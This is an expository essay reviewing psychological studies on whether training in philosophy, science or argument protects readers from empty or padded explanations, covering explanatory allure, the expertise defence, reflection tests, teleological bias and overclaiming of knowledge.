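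The lizard text has the same weakness as the curse-of-knowledge item. The added sentence may hint at the good explanation, since it is the only sentence in the bad version that mentions aggression. Philosophers learn to read an argument in its strongest form, so they may be especially likely to infer the good explanation from it and credit the writer with their own reasoning.

### Undergraduates and online workers

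The lizard experiment gives the view some indirect support. Its 259 participants were 112 undergraduates in psychology classes and 147 workers from Mechanical Turk. The two groups rated good explanations almost identically, at 1.77 and 1.76 on a scale from −3 to +3. But the undergraduates rated bad explanations lower, at an average of 0.24 compared with the workers' 0.76, so the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations was about 50% larger. The texts came from six sciences, and few of the students could have known much about all of them.

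Irrelevant material also impaired the workers' judgment more than the students'. Adding material from the next more basic science raised the workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80, so the gap between them shrank from 1.19 to 0.81. The students' gap did not change reliably, and the difference between the two groups was only just reliable. The students may still have liked the material. Judging from the published averages, it raised their ratings by roughly 0.15 points, against 0.28 for the workers. Since Wilson and colleagues later found no such rise, the students' larger gap between good and bad explanations is the safer of the two results.

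It is less clear that education produced the larger gap. The researchers suggest that an academic environment encourages scepticism, but nearly 90 per cent of the workers had also been to college, so this explanation requires the scepticism to fade after graduation. The researchers also excluded 40 of 152 undergraduates for failing attention checks, compared with 20 of 167 workers. The remaining students had therefore been screened more strictly for careful reading, and careful readers are probably better at noticing empty explanations. Participants also took tests of reflective thinking, logical reasoning and scientific literacy, which bear more directly on the question, but the conference paper omits those results for brevity.

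Training in argument may also add less than its advocates suppose, because untrained people are already fairly good at telling good explanations from bad ones. Averaged over both groups, good explanations scored 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, and the difference held in all six sciences. "The good ones are always better than the bad," Weisberg said in Penn's announcement of the research, *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*. If most people can recognise a circular explanation, training may instead change how often they look for one.

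### The bat and the ball

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures something close to that. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, and people who get the answer wrong have usually not checked the first number that came to mind.

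Philosophers do somewhat better than other people on this test. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reviews the evidence in a blog post, *Certain Philosophical Views Correlate with Reasoning Errors …even among PhDs*. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with more philosophical training were less likely to give the intuitive wrong answer. In his own data, Byrd then found that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in philosophy made the error less often than others. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations, which would put the average philosopher at about the 63rd percentile of everyone else. Many of the philosophers still got one or two questions wrong.

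Neither finding shows that philosophy courses made the difference, since people who enjoy catching their own mistakes may be more likely to study philosophy. The same doubt applies to philosophy students' high scores on American graduate admissions tests, which Byrd also mentions. He cites better evidence from Alvarez-Ortiz (2007), which addresses the effect of courses on the people who take them. According to Alvarez-Ortiz, courses in analytic philosophy and in argument mapping (drawing an argument as a diagram) improve students' critical thinking more than courses in critical thinking do.

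Reflection scores may also partly measure ease with numbers. In *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023), Byrd reports two larger studies of 1,299 laypeople and philosophers in total. People who scored well on reflection tests leaned towards atheism and towards harming one person to save several, as earlier research had found. But most of the links between reflection and philosophical views were no longer detectable once he controlled for numeracy, open-mindedness and other factors. This result concerns people's opinions and doesn't cancel the philosophers' higher scores, but it makes it risky to treat those scores as a pure measure of the habit of checking.

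Suppose the tests do measure reflection. A satisfying explanation would then be like the answer "10 cents", which comes easily and feels right, and a reflective reader would be more likely to recheck it. Anyone can find that "10 cents" is wrong by adding it to $1.10, but a philosopher rereading the jargon about candles and cancer has no such check and can only notice that a step is missing. That may be enough for her to withhold credit from a circular explanation, but it won't help her recognise a false one.

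The psychologist Deanna Kuhn made the strongest claim for training in argument. In a 1991 passage that Byrd quotes, she describes asking people for evidence for their theories, alternative theories, counterarguments and rebuttals. The philosophers did this perfectly, though none had special expertise in the questions, and she concluded that people can attain "expertise in the reasoning process itself, independent of any particular content". Writing their own explanations made Cruz and Lombrozo's laypeople less satisfied with jargon, and someone who habitually looks for alternatives and objections might get this benefit without prompting. But Kuhn asked her philosophers for counterarguments, whereas someone reading a magazine article or rating explanations on a slider has to think of looking for them.

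### The expertise defence

Philosophers have their own reasons to ask whether their training protects them. They often test a theory against an imagined case, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If a theory implies that diverting the trolley is wrong, and philosophers think that's mistaken, they count it against the theory. Since the early 2000s, researchers in experimental philosophy have presented such cases to laypeople and found that the laypeople's verdicts, or intuitions, shift with things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a case or the order in which people read the cases. Some of these researchers infer that philosophers' verdicts are unreliable too.

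Supporters of the expertise defence say that philosophers have an expertise laypeople lack, which makes their verdicts steadier and more accurate. They compare philosophers with mathematicians, whose hunches about mathematics deserve more trust than other people's. According to *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot, 2022), philosophers have defended three versions of this claim, often together. The methodological version is that philosophers have more practice with imagined cases and know which details to attend to. The epistemological version is that they know more about the subject of the case, as ethicists know more about ethics. The linguistic version is that they are better at handling concepts in general, so they read a description as its writer meant it and set aside a word's usual suggestions when the context rules them out.

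The epistemological version amounts to a claim about domain training, where the domain is ethics or the theory of knowledge. The linguistic version is closest to the claim about training in argument, because a reader could use linguistic skill on any text.

Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues replied to the defence in 2010, distinguishing several advantages philosophers might have, such as better-organised concepts, better theories of the subject or better thinking skills. Each is an empirical claim that the comparison with mathematicians does not establish. Mathematicians find out that a hunch was wrong when the proof fails or someone finds a counterexample. Philosophers seldom get such clear correction of a verdict on a trolley case, so it is less obvious that practice improves their verdicts.

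### Philosophers' verdicts on cases

Experiments on the expertise defence measure something different from explanatory allure. Their participants judge whether an act is permissible or whether a character knows something, whereas the philosophers in the 2019 comparison with graduates in six sciences rated explanations. A trolley case comes without stated reasons, so people trained to check reasons have little to check, and they may do better with a text that tries to explain something. But people also rate how satisfying an explanation is quickly and without setting out their grounds, and irrelevant features might affect both kinds of judgement in the same way.

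The experiments gave evidence against the defence. By 2022, Fischer and colleagues had counted eight studies that clearly compared philosophers with laypeople and tested whether the philosophers' judgments were steadier. All eight concerned ethics or related topics such as free will, and in all of them irrelevant factors or biases influenced the philosophers.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published the best-known of these studies in 2012 and 2015. They gave trolley problems and related cases to ethicists and laypeople in different orders. The order affected both groups' verdicts to the same extent. The effect was no smaller when participants were prompted to reflect or when they reported greater expertise on the particular issues. Neither domain training nor argument training protected the ethicists, even on cases they know especially well, where one would most expect it to.

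The order effect may not be a failure of reasoning, however. Someone who has just judged one trolley case may want to judge the next consistently with it, and philosophers learn to value consistency. Their first verdict would then influence their second. Two people who reason equally carefully can reach different verdicts because they started from different cases, and a group that cares more about consistency could show a larger order effect than a careless one, which makes the equal size of the effects harder to interpret. But this would not explain why the ethicists, who had presumably thought about such cases before the experiment, had no settled verdicts.

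Later studies of moral judgement found at most a small advantage for philosophers. In 2020 Alex Wiegmann and colleagues found that expert ethicists were no less sensitive than laypeople to order or to irrelevant extra answer options. In 2021 Joachim Horvath and Wiegmann tested a range of framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same situation produce different verdicts. The ethicists showed almost as many of these effects as the laypeople did. Of these biases, framing is arguably the most similar to explanatory allure, because in both the wording changes people's judgement without changing the substance.

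Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested philosophers on Robert Nozick's imagined machine that could give a person a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Most philosophers treat reluctance to enter it as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing of value. Laypeople have trouble answering consistently, and some who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr reports that philosophers are not immune to such biases. This test is fairer than the trolley experiments to the view that training in argument protects readers, because inconsistency is a logical fault that such training ought to help people find. But refusing the machine while recommending it to a stranger may not be inconsistent, since a person might want a life in contact with reality and still hesitate to press that preference on someone whose life could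 be miserable.

Philosophers do a little better when judging what counts as knowledge. No independent measure shows which judgments are correct, so researchers compare people's answers with the textbook consensus. In 2016, Horvath and Wiegmann found that expert epistemologists, who study knowledge, only partially agreed with it. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier gave philosophers and laypeople six cases based on thought experiments in theoretical philosophy, and the philosophers came significantly closer to the consensus on three. This test favours philosophers, who may have learned the answers from textbooks. John Turri found in 2013 that laypeople also moved towards the textbook answer when the materials made the relevant details more obvious, so some of the philosophers' advantage may come from knowing which details matter.

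Thought experiments in physics have known answers, so Schindler and Saint-Germier could measure accuracy directly in their 2020 study. A clear majority of both physicists and laypeople answered five of the six cases correctly. The physicists did better on half of the cases, but, as Fischer and colleagues point out, not on the ones that called for more knowledge of physics. With only six cases, this could be chance. If it isn't, something other than knowledge of physics helped the physicists, perhaps a general skill in thinking through hypothetical cases.

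### Seeing the problems behind you

Fischer and colleagues tested the linguistic version of the defence with single sentences, so that neither practice with thought experiments nor subject knowledge could help. They asked 92 psychology undergraduates and 94 philosophers with doctorates, 22 of whom specialised in the philosophy of perception, to rate how plausible each sentence was from 1 to 5.

The researchers built the sentences around a bias in how people understand words with several related senses. "See" usually means seeing with the eyes, which implies that the thing seen is in front of the person. It can also mean "know about", as in "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him", where the problems are in Jack's past. To understand this sentence, a reader has to drop the idea that the problems are in front of Jack. The researchers expected the dominant visual sense to make this hard,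 so that the sentence would seem odd. "Jack is aware of the problems that lie behind him" means the same thing, but people mostly use "aware of" for knowledge, so the idea should be easier to drop. The difference between the two sentences' ratings indicates how strong the bias is. Other sentences put a visible thing behind the person, such as a spot on a wall.

These are the differences in favour of "aware of", in standard deviations:

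| Group | People | Visible thing behind the person | Problem in the person's past |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychology undergraduates** | 92 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| **Philosophers of other subjects** | 72 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| **Philosophers of perception** | 22 | 1.95 | 0.78 |

Philosophers showed the larger difference in both columns mainly because they rated the "aware of" sentences higher. All three groups rated the "see" sentences about equally, which suggests that the philosophers were not more biased. Someone can be aware of a spot on the wall behind him because he saw it earlier, and philosophers were clearly better than students at finding this reading. With past problems they had only a slight advantage, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

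Fischer and colleagues conclude that philosophers are probably better at setting aside what a word normally suggests, but that this skill doesn't protect them from the bias it seems best suited to prevent. Students and philosophers who work outside perception gave nearly identical average ratings to the sentences about past problems with "see". With samples of this size, there could still be a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

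A low rating for "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" may not be an error. The researchers judged accuracy against a plain paraphrase, that Jack knows what problems he had in the past, which students in an earlier study had rated 4.03 out of 5. The "see" sentence got about 3. But it mixes a metaphor of sight with one of position, and a reader sensitive to style might find it awkward. Like the neuroscientists who marked down padded explanations, the philosophers may have been responding to a real defect.

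The comparison between the groups also somewhat overstates the benefit of training in philosophy. The undergraduates were about 20 years old on average, while the philosophers were in their mid-forties and had doctorates and many more years of reading. The researchers' checks ruled out age and gender as explanations, but a historian or a lawyer with a similar education might have read the "aware of" sentences just as well. Showing that training in argument improves comprehension would require comparing philosophers with such people.

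This bias also works somewhat differently from an irrelevant remark about the brain. A word triggers the biasing association before the reader has finished the sentence, whereas the remark about frontal-lobe circuits is a separate claim that a reader can strike out. Philosophers could fail to suppress the association and still notice that the remark contributes nothing. They would have to examine the remark to notice this, however, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that prompting ethicists to reflect on a judgement doesn't always change it.

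Fischer and colleagues also considered whether specialists might make mistakes that laypeople avoid. In ten influential books on the philosophy of perception, 91 per cent of the uses of "aware of" that they could classify concerned perception, against 21 per cent in a sample of ordinary British English. Philosophers of perception might therefore have come to associate the phrase with sight and had trouble with sentences that puzzled nobody else. The study included only 22 of these specialists, who rated sentences about being "aware of" past problems slightly lower than other philosophers did, but the difference was well within chance. The researchers think that even specialists meet the phrase too rarely in such books, and too often elsewhere, for their reading to change what they associate it with.

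## The case that training leaves readers exposed, or exposes them more

In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, philosophers with doctorates rated the "see" sentences much as undergraduates did. Results like this encourage a more pessimistic view of training. The weaker version is that training adds knowledge without removing people's earlier intuitions, so a trained reader falls back on them when she is rushed or not paying attention. The stronger version is that training raises people's confidence faster than their understanding, which could leave a graduate a worse judge of what she knows than someone who never studied the subject.

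The two claims predict different mistakes. If people keep the intuitions they had before training, they should make the same mistakes as laypeople, though perhaps less often. If training raises confidence more than understanding, they should overrate their understanding most in their own field, where laypeople have some reason to doubt theirs.

### Biology professors and plants

Most adults know that the earth orbits the sun. But when they have to judge the statement as fast as they can, they often call it false. Those who call it true take longer than they do to judge "the moon orbits the earth", which doesn't contradict what they believed as children. Psychologists use timed tests like this to look for beliefs that education has suppressed but not erased.

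Young children tend to think that moving objects and natural things such as rivers are alive, and that plants are not. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) had undergraduates quickly sort things into living and nonliving. The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with natural things than with artefacts, and with moving things than with still ones.

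Goldberg and Thompson-Schill then gave the test to university biology professors who, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, taught at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had about 25 years' teaching experience. The professors showed the same pattern. Their extra difficulty with plants was significantly smaller than the students', but they did little better than the students with nonliving things such as clouds and rivers.

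Scientific American concluded that a lifetime of scientific training had not overcome the tendency to see plants as artefacts. This summary is harsh, because the professors had improved specifically on living things. Biologists spend years thinking about plants and no time on whether clouds are alive, so they improved on the material they had studied, as we would expect if domain training helps. Part of the professors' remaining difficulty may also have come from age rather than childhood beliefs, because older people respond more slowly, and slow responders usually show larger differences in time between easy and hard items.

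A professor who needs a fraction of a second longer to decide that a fern is alive still gets the answer right, and a delay that short hardly matters to someone reading an article. The delay shows that the intuition is still there, but not whether it ever changes a reader's conclusions.

### Purposes in nature

A study of physical scientists is more relevant to reading, because its participants judged explanations. "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is a teleological explanation, meaning that it explains something by a purpose it serves. Scientists reject such explanations for most natural phenomena. Trees, for example, produced oxygen long before there were animals like us to breathe it, and would produce it without them. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked whether scientists still find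 such explanations appealing when they have no time to think.

In the first study, physical scientists from leading American universities judged explanations true or false. Some had about three seconds for each, and others had no time limit. The hurried scientists accepted more explanations that gave things an unwarranted purpose. They stayed accurate on control statements, so the time limit hadn't just made them careless. The time limit affected undergraduates and other adults of the scientists' age in the same way, but both groups accepted more of these explanations overall than the scientists did.

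The second study compared the scientists with academics in the humanities. According to the British Psychological Society, the humanities scholars also accepted more purpose-based explanations when hurried. They accepted fewer than college students did and no more than the scientists. Specialised knowledge of physics or chemistry therefore gave no measurable protection beyond that of a long education in another subject, or of being the kind of person who stays at university that long. In Eriksson's study, by contrast, graduates in technical subjects resisted the meaningless equation and humanities graduates didn't. People learn to read equations in particular courses, but they don't get the idea that things exist for a purpose from any course, which may be why no particular course removes it.

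The three-second limit is closer to ordinary reading than it looks. Adults read about four words a second, so three seconds is about enough to read a twelve-word sentence once. The scientists had time to read at a normal speed but not to pause afterwards, and people skimming an abstract or a news story don't pause much either. The limit is less like refereeing, where a scientist can spend all afternoon on a sentence, and the unhurried scientists did do better.

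The wording leaves more room for doubt. "So that" can introduce a purpose or a result, and a scientist in a hurry might agree that trees produce oxygen with the result that animals can breathe. She would have misread the sentence without making any mistake about trees. Control statements wouldn't reveal this unless they were ambiguous in the same way. But the comparison with unhurried scientists shows that scientists needed time to settle on the stricter reading, and a careless writer could exploit that.

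Technical jargon poses another difficulty for the weaker claim. Children presumably see purposes in nature before anyone teaches them science, but they have no early intuition that the frontal lobe explains things. Once a reader learns what a technical term means, she may stop assuming that it makes up for a missing reason, even if her belief in purposes lasts for life.

Coley and Tanner (2015) suggest that university biology teaching might strengthen three intuitive habits of thought: explaining by purpose, assuming that the members of a species share a hidden essence, and understanding other organisms by analogy with people. Biology majors and other students both agreed with misconceptions often, but the link between a misconception and the habit it seemed to come from was stronger among the majors. A stronger link doesn't mean more misconceptions, though. Biology students may hold their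 views about organisms more consistently, right or wrong, because they have thought about them more. The study also compared different students instead of following the same ones, so the majors may have differed from the start.

### Explaining one's own subject

The main evidence for the stronger claim, that training exposes readers more, comes from Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016). They used the same before-and-after ratings as studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. In general, people who knew more about an area were more confident that they could explain it, but after writing a full explanation, they were surprised by how little they understood.

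The first experiment dealt with what Fisher and Keil call passive expertise, which is mere familiarity with a topic. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, while people with less education overrated their ability. Taken alone, this result suggests that education improves calibration.

Better-educated people judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately, but in the second experiment they too overrated it when the topics related to their college major.

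In their third experiment, Fisher and Keil looked for the cause of the error and attributed it to people failing to recognise how much detail they had forgotten. An economics graduate, for example, might have been able to derive the effect of an interest-rate rise on the exchange rate fifteen years ago. She remembers having understood it, and may still remember the conclusion, so she doesn't notice that she has forgotten the steps in between. She has no such memory to mislead her about a subject she never studied.

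If forgetting is the cause, the experiment tested people who had once studied a subject and were not necessarily experts in it. Someone who uses a derivation every week has no chance to forget it, and someone who teaches it is reminded each year which steps are hard. The neuroscientists who rated explanations in the 2008 and 2024 studies worked or trained in their field, so they may have been less prone to this error than graduates who had left it. Fisher and Keil's result fits the many readers who studied a subject once and now read about it in the newspaper.

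It is also unclear what a drop in self-ratings measures. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in each of their experiments that trying to explain one thing led people to report knowing less about others. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for instance, participants reported knowing less about how snow forms. Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow, so some of the drop must be a general loss of confidence or a stricter idea of what counts as understanding.

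This partly confirms the illusion but also complicates Fisher and Keil's account. Educated people were accurate on familiar topics but not on their own subject, perhaps because they judge themselves more strictly there. A general loss of confidence doesn't explain the difference. A chemistry graduate who tries to explain why salt dissolves knows how long the full answer is and may mark herself down for falling short of it, while someone explaining an everyday topic has only the everyday answer in mind. Her first rating would then be too generous and her second too harsh. Having independent judges mark the explanations, as Cruz and Lombrozo did with laypeople, would help separate the two errors.

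Philosophers and psychologists had already asked whether working scientists share the illusion. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, argued from Keil's experiments on laypeople that scientists may also mistake a sense of understanding for actual understanding, and suggested that they change how they explain things. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, noted that scientists' own understanding may be nearly as patchy as laypeople's, and proposed that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. If Keil is right, a scientist can misjudge how deeply she understands something and still do good science, provided she knows whom to ask and overconfidence doesn't persuade her that she needn't.

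### Terms that nobody could know

It is hard to check people's ratings of their own understanding. Asking about invented terms avoids this problem, because nobody can know them. Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they know such terms.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, mixed made-up financial terms such as "annualized credit" with real ones and asked people how well they knew each. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know the made-up terms better, regardless of their actual knowledge. Another study found the same pattern within particular subjects. People who thought they knew biology, for example, overclaimed about biology. When the researchers warned participants in a third study that some of the terms did not exist, the relationship was as strong as before, which suggests that the self-rated experts weren't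 just trying to impress.

These findings could still mean that some people exaggerate everything. The last study addressed that possibility by changing people's opinion of themselves. According to its abstract, relayed by Bownds (2015) in *Overclaiming*, an easy geography quiz led participants to think better of their geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with nonexistent places than those who took a hard quiz. The British Psychological Society concluded that feeling like an expert makes people more likely to think "seen it!" when a cue is ambiguous.

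However, the easy quiz raised people's confidence without teaching them any geography, whereas training raises both confidence and knowledge. The 2015 paper therefore shows the effect of confidence alone, not the effect of a degree. The same researchers studied the effect of knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024). Combining 17 of their own studies, they found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent terms in it. They found the same when comparing experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and in an experiment that manipulated expertise. They call the protection modest.

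The two papers are compatible, and a rough formula shows what they imply together. Suppose a course raises how expert a student feels by Δ*F* and how much she knows by Δ*K*, and that *f* and *k* are the strengths of the two influences on overclaiming. Then, to a first approximation,

change in overclaiming = *f* Δ*F* − *k* Δ*K*.

Training makes overclaiming worse when Δ*F*/Δ*K* is larger than *k*/*f*, that is, when confidence grows too fast relative to knowledge. According to the 2024 paper, real knowledge protects people more when they feel like experts, so *k* is larger for someone who considers herself an expert. This helps specialists, who usually have both the confidence and the knowledge, more than people who became confident before they acquired the knowledge.

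The 2024 paper also found that knowledgeable people judged their own knowledge more automatically, and that more automatic judgments were associated with less false familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have convinced themselves that they recognised a made-up term. But the scientists in Kelemen and colleagues' study did worse without time to deliberate. Time helps people apply a rule, such as the rule that trees don't have purposes. Someone trying to remember whether she has heard of "annualized credit" has no such rule, and the longer she searches her memory, the more half-relevant associations she finds.

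Asking people about terms nobody could know is an extreme test. Overclaiming also varies with the informational setting in which people meet the terms, according to a summary of later work by the same team in OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the work. Questions with right and wrong answers are a more ordinary test. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) had experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment answer such questions and rate their confidence. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong.

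An invented example shows how someone can be better calibrated on average and no more doubtful about her mistakes:

| | Answers right | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonexpert** | 50% | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| **Expert** | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 75% |

The nonexpert's confidence exceeds her accuracy by 20 points and the expert's by 5. Yet the expert would have trouble finding her errors by relying on a feeling of doubt, because she is 75 per cent sure of them. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says in *The Overconfidence Game* that experts could be less overconfident because they get more answers right. Han and Dunning also calculated resolution, which measures how much a person's success rate differs between the answers she is sure of and those she isn't. Experts' resolution was as low as nonexperts'.

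The comparison of wrong answers is slightly unfair to the experts. Nonexperts get all sorts of questions wrong, including many where they know they are guessing. The questions a climate scientist gets wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong answer, which would make anyone confident. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that both groups got wrong. Even so, on the questions that experts tend to get wrong, an expert reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

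### A little training

The formula suggests that education is most dangerous at the beginning. Atir and Dunning (2025) tested this in *Learning More Than You Can Know* by measuring students' overclaiming before and after a semester of introductory finance and comparing the change with that in a class on another subject. According to the publisher's announcement, *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (INFORMS, 2025), claimed knowledge of made-up financial terms rose by 56 per cent among the finance students and 8 per cent in the other class. Percentages can make a small change look large if students claimed little to begin with, but the difference between the classes is considerable. The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even with an incentive attached.

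A class in psychology and law produced the same result, and its students still overclaimed more two years later, so end-of-term enthusiasm does not explain the finding. But students choose their courses, and those who enrol in finance may change differently from those who don't, even without the class. Two further experiments removed that choice. Atir and Dunning randomly assigned online participants to a short lesson on GPS or on something unrelated. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of bogus GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson had not covered, after the researchers adjusted for their scores on a test of it.

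Atir and Dunning found two reasons why students claimed to know terms they had never met. The students came to see themselves as more expert, and they had learned enough of the subject to make up a plausible meaning for an unfamiliar term. The second reason is more troubling for readers of explanations. Laypeople in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment presumably assumed that some chemist understood the word "dryholysis". A student who has just learned that hydrolysis means splitting a molecule with water might work out a meaning for "dryholysis", believe she understands it, and see no reason to ask anybody. This is a guess, since Atir and Dunning measured what people claimed to know, not how they rated explanations. It could explain why a course did not reduce the neuroscience students' liking for irrelevant neuroscience in 2008.

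Teachers are a useful test of partial training, because many read about the brain without having studied it. In 2012 Sanne Dekker and colleagues gave 32 statements about the brain and learning to 242 teachers in Britain and the Netherlands, all of them interested in the neuroscience of learning. Fifteen of the statements were neuromyths, popular misconceptions phrased in the language of neuroscience, such as the claim that children learn better when teaching matches their preferred "learning style". The teachers believed about half of the myths, though they got around 70 per cent of the general statements about the brain right. Those with more general knowledge of the brain believed more of the myths.

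The survey's format may have produced this correlation, so it may be weaker support than it looks for the view that a little knowledge makes matters worse. Teachers could say that a statement was correct, that it was incorrect or that they didn't know. Someone who rarely admits to not knowing will get more of the general statements right and also agree with more myths. The correlation may therefore reflect a willingness to commit to an answer, which is related to overclaiming, rather than any effect of knowledge on false beliefs. The teachers were also enthusiasts, who pick up facts and myths from the same magazines.

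In 2017, Lauren Macdonald and colleagues used an online survey in the United States to compare how many of seven classic myths different groups believed, including the learning-styles myth and the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. On average, the 3,045 members of the general public accepted 68 per cent of the myths, the 598 educators 56 per cent, and the 234 people with a lot of exposure to neuroscience 46 per cent. A graduate degree, neuroscience courses and reading peer-reviewed science were all associated with fewer errors.

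The 2017 figures contradict the idea that training in neuroscience makes people more gullible about the brain, at least for people with a good deal of it. But the trained group still accepted nearly half the myths, and the myth about learning styles was among the most popular in every group. Someone can take several neuroscience courses without any of them mentioning learning styles.

Experiments on explanations point the same way. Väth and colleagues mention that, in a 2016 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, people who had taken science courses or scored higher on scientific literacy were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. This too is a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely to take science courses. But if a few courses generally made people easier to fool, one would expect the opposite result. There is good evidence that introductory teaching can harm students'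 judgment of what they know, but only weak evidence that it makes them more likely to accept bad explanations from others.

### Overconfidence and being taken in

That distinction is the main reply to the stronger claim. A psychologist may think she can explain how memory works, find that she can't when she tries, and still see at once that a remark about the frontal lobe adds nothing to someone else's explanation. She has to recall every step to write out a mechanism from memory, but she only has to notice whether a step is there to judge a written one.

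The available ratings favour the reply. If overconfidence in their own field made people easier to impress there, irrelevant neuroscience should appeal more to people with more expertise, but in Väth and colleagues' survey it appealed to them less. The survey recorded qualifications but not how expert people felt, so it can't show whether the more overconfident neuroscientists were more easily taken in than the modest ones. It does show that any overconfidence they had wasn't enough to cancel the benefit of knowing the field.

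Fisher and Keil's second experiment holds up as a finding about how graduates view their own understanding. Atir and Dunning's GPS experiments remain the best evidence that teaching itself can cause overclaiming, because the lesson was randomly assigned. Neither shows that an explanation fooled anyone. Kelemen and colleagues' finding is about explanations and applies to quick reading, with the reservation about "so that". Goldberg and Thompson-Schill's study of professors is the least informative about readers, because the professors judged no explanations and mostly had trouble with things outside biology.

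Overconfidence could still plausibly make readers easier to fool. In Cruz and Lombrozo's research, laypeople became less impressed by jargon after writing an explanation of their own. Overconfident readers are unlikely to try this exercise, which might correct them, because they think they already understand the subject. INFORMS reports that Atir and Dunning recommend short quizzes, having students explain things to each other, and openly discussing what a course leaves out. An experiment could test whether these also help with reading by giving students a circular, jargon-filled explanation from their own subject at the end of term and asking half of them to explain the matter themselves before rating it.

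## Whether protection carries over to another field

A neuroscientist who recognizes an empty explanation about the frontal lobe may do so because she knows the subject or because she checks arguments well. It is hard to tell which from her reading in neuroscience, where she does both at once. But most of her reading is on other subjects. An article about inflation separates the two explanations, because she brings a long scientific education to it but no special knowledge of economics.

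Suppose an irrelevant technical remark raises a layperson's rating of an explanation by half a point. If knowing a field's terms protects readers, an irrelevant remark about monetary policy should raise a neuroscientist's rating by the same half point. If a habit of asking what each sentence contributes protects them, the remark should raise her rating little or not at all, and a philosopher with the same habit but no scientific training should do equally well.

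The effect of overconfidence is harder to predict. Someone who considers herself an expert might feel able to understand any technical text, supply the missing connection herself and give the remark more than half a point. But her confidence would have to carry over from one subject to another, and Atir and colleagues found that people who thought they knew biology overclaimed about biology in particular. The risk is probably greatest in neighbouring fields. A chemist who took a year of undergraduate biology is in roughly the same position as Atir and Dunning's students at the end of their finance course. She knows enough vocabulary to invent a meaning for a term but not enough biology to check it.

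The table gives the allure effect that each account implies for someone with graduate training:

| What training changes | Own field | Neighbouring field | Distant field |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the field** | None | Smaller than a layperson's | Same as a layperson's |
| **Habit of checking arguments** | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| **Confidence, faster than knowledge** | Depends on how much she has forgotten | Larger than a layperson's | Same as a layperson's, unless confidence spreads |

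### Graduates in six sciences and philosophy

In their 2019 study, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked 580 people with graduate-level training in one of six sciences or in philosophy to judge explanations. The philosophers are useful for this question because they have training in argument and, for the most part, none in the sciences.

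The study followed the researchers' 2016 work with laypeople, in which they ordered the sciences from social science down to physics. According to Penn Today, Hopkins called the order "partly intuitive", and she and Weisberg wrote the explanations with experts from across the University of Pennsylvania.

Every padded text involves two fields, because the irrelevant material comes from a more fundamental science than the topic. When a text about lizards includes an irrelevant remark about chemistry, a biologist is the expert on the topic, but a chemist knows more about the padding. In Eriksson's experiment, knowing equations protected readers, but being close to the topic did not. If that holds for other kinds of padding, the chemist is better protected than the biologist. Researchers who defined a reader's "own field" by topic alone would count the chemist as an outsider and might wrongly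 conclude that protection had carried over from another field.

Väth and colleagues report that experts in the 2019 study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of 2.19 points. Laypeople in the 2016 study had a gap of 1.23 on a scale from −3 to +3. The experts' advantage comes almost entirely from the bad explanations, which they rated about 1.2 points lower than the laypeople did. They also rated the good ones about a quarter of a point lower.

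A gap this wide probably doesn't come only from people judging their own subject. Suppose that the ratings were spread evenly over the six sciences, so that at most one in six concerned the reader's own field. Even if every expert had judged her own field perfectly, giving each good explanation +3 and each bad one −3, the average gap in the other fields would still have to be

(2.19 − 6 × 1/6) ÷ (5/6) ≈ 1.43.

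With a more believable gap of 3 points in the reader's own field, the figure for other fields rises to about 2.0. Both are wider than the laypeople's gap. However, this inference assumes that the ratings were spread evenly across fields. If half of them concerned the reader's own field, a gap there of a little over 3 points would account for the experts' whole advantage. The two samples may also have differed in more than training, since someone who finished a doctorate in physics may have been good at noticing weak explanations before she started.

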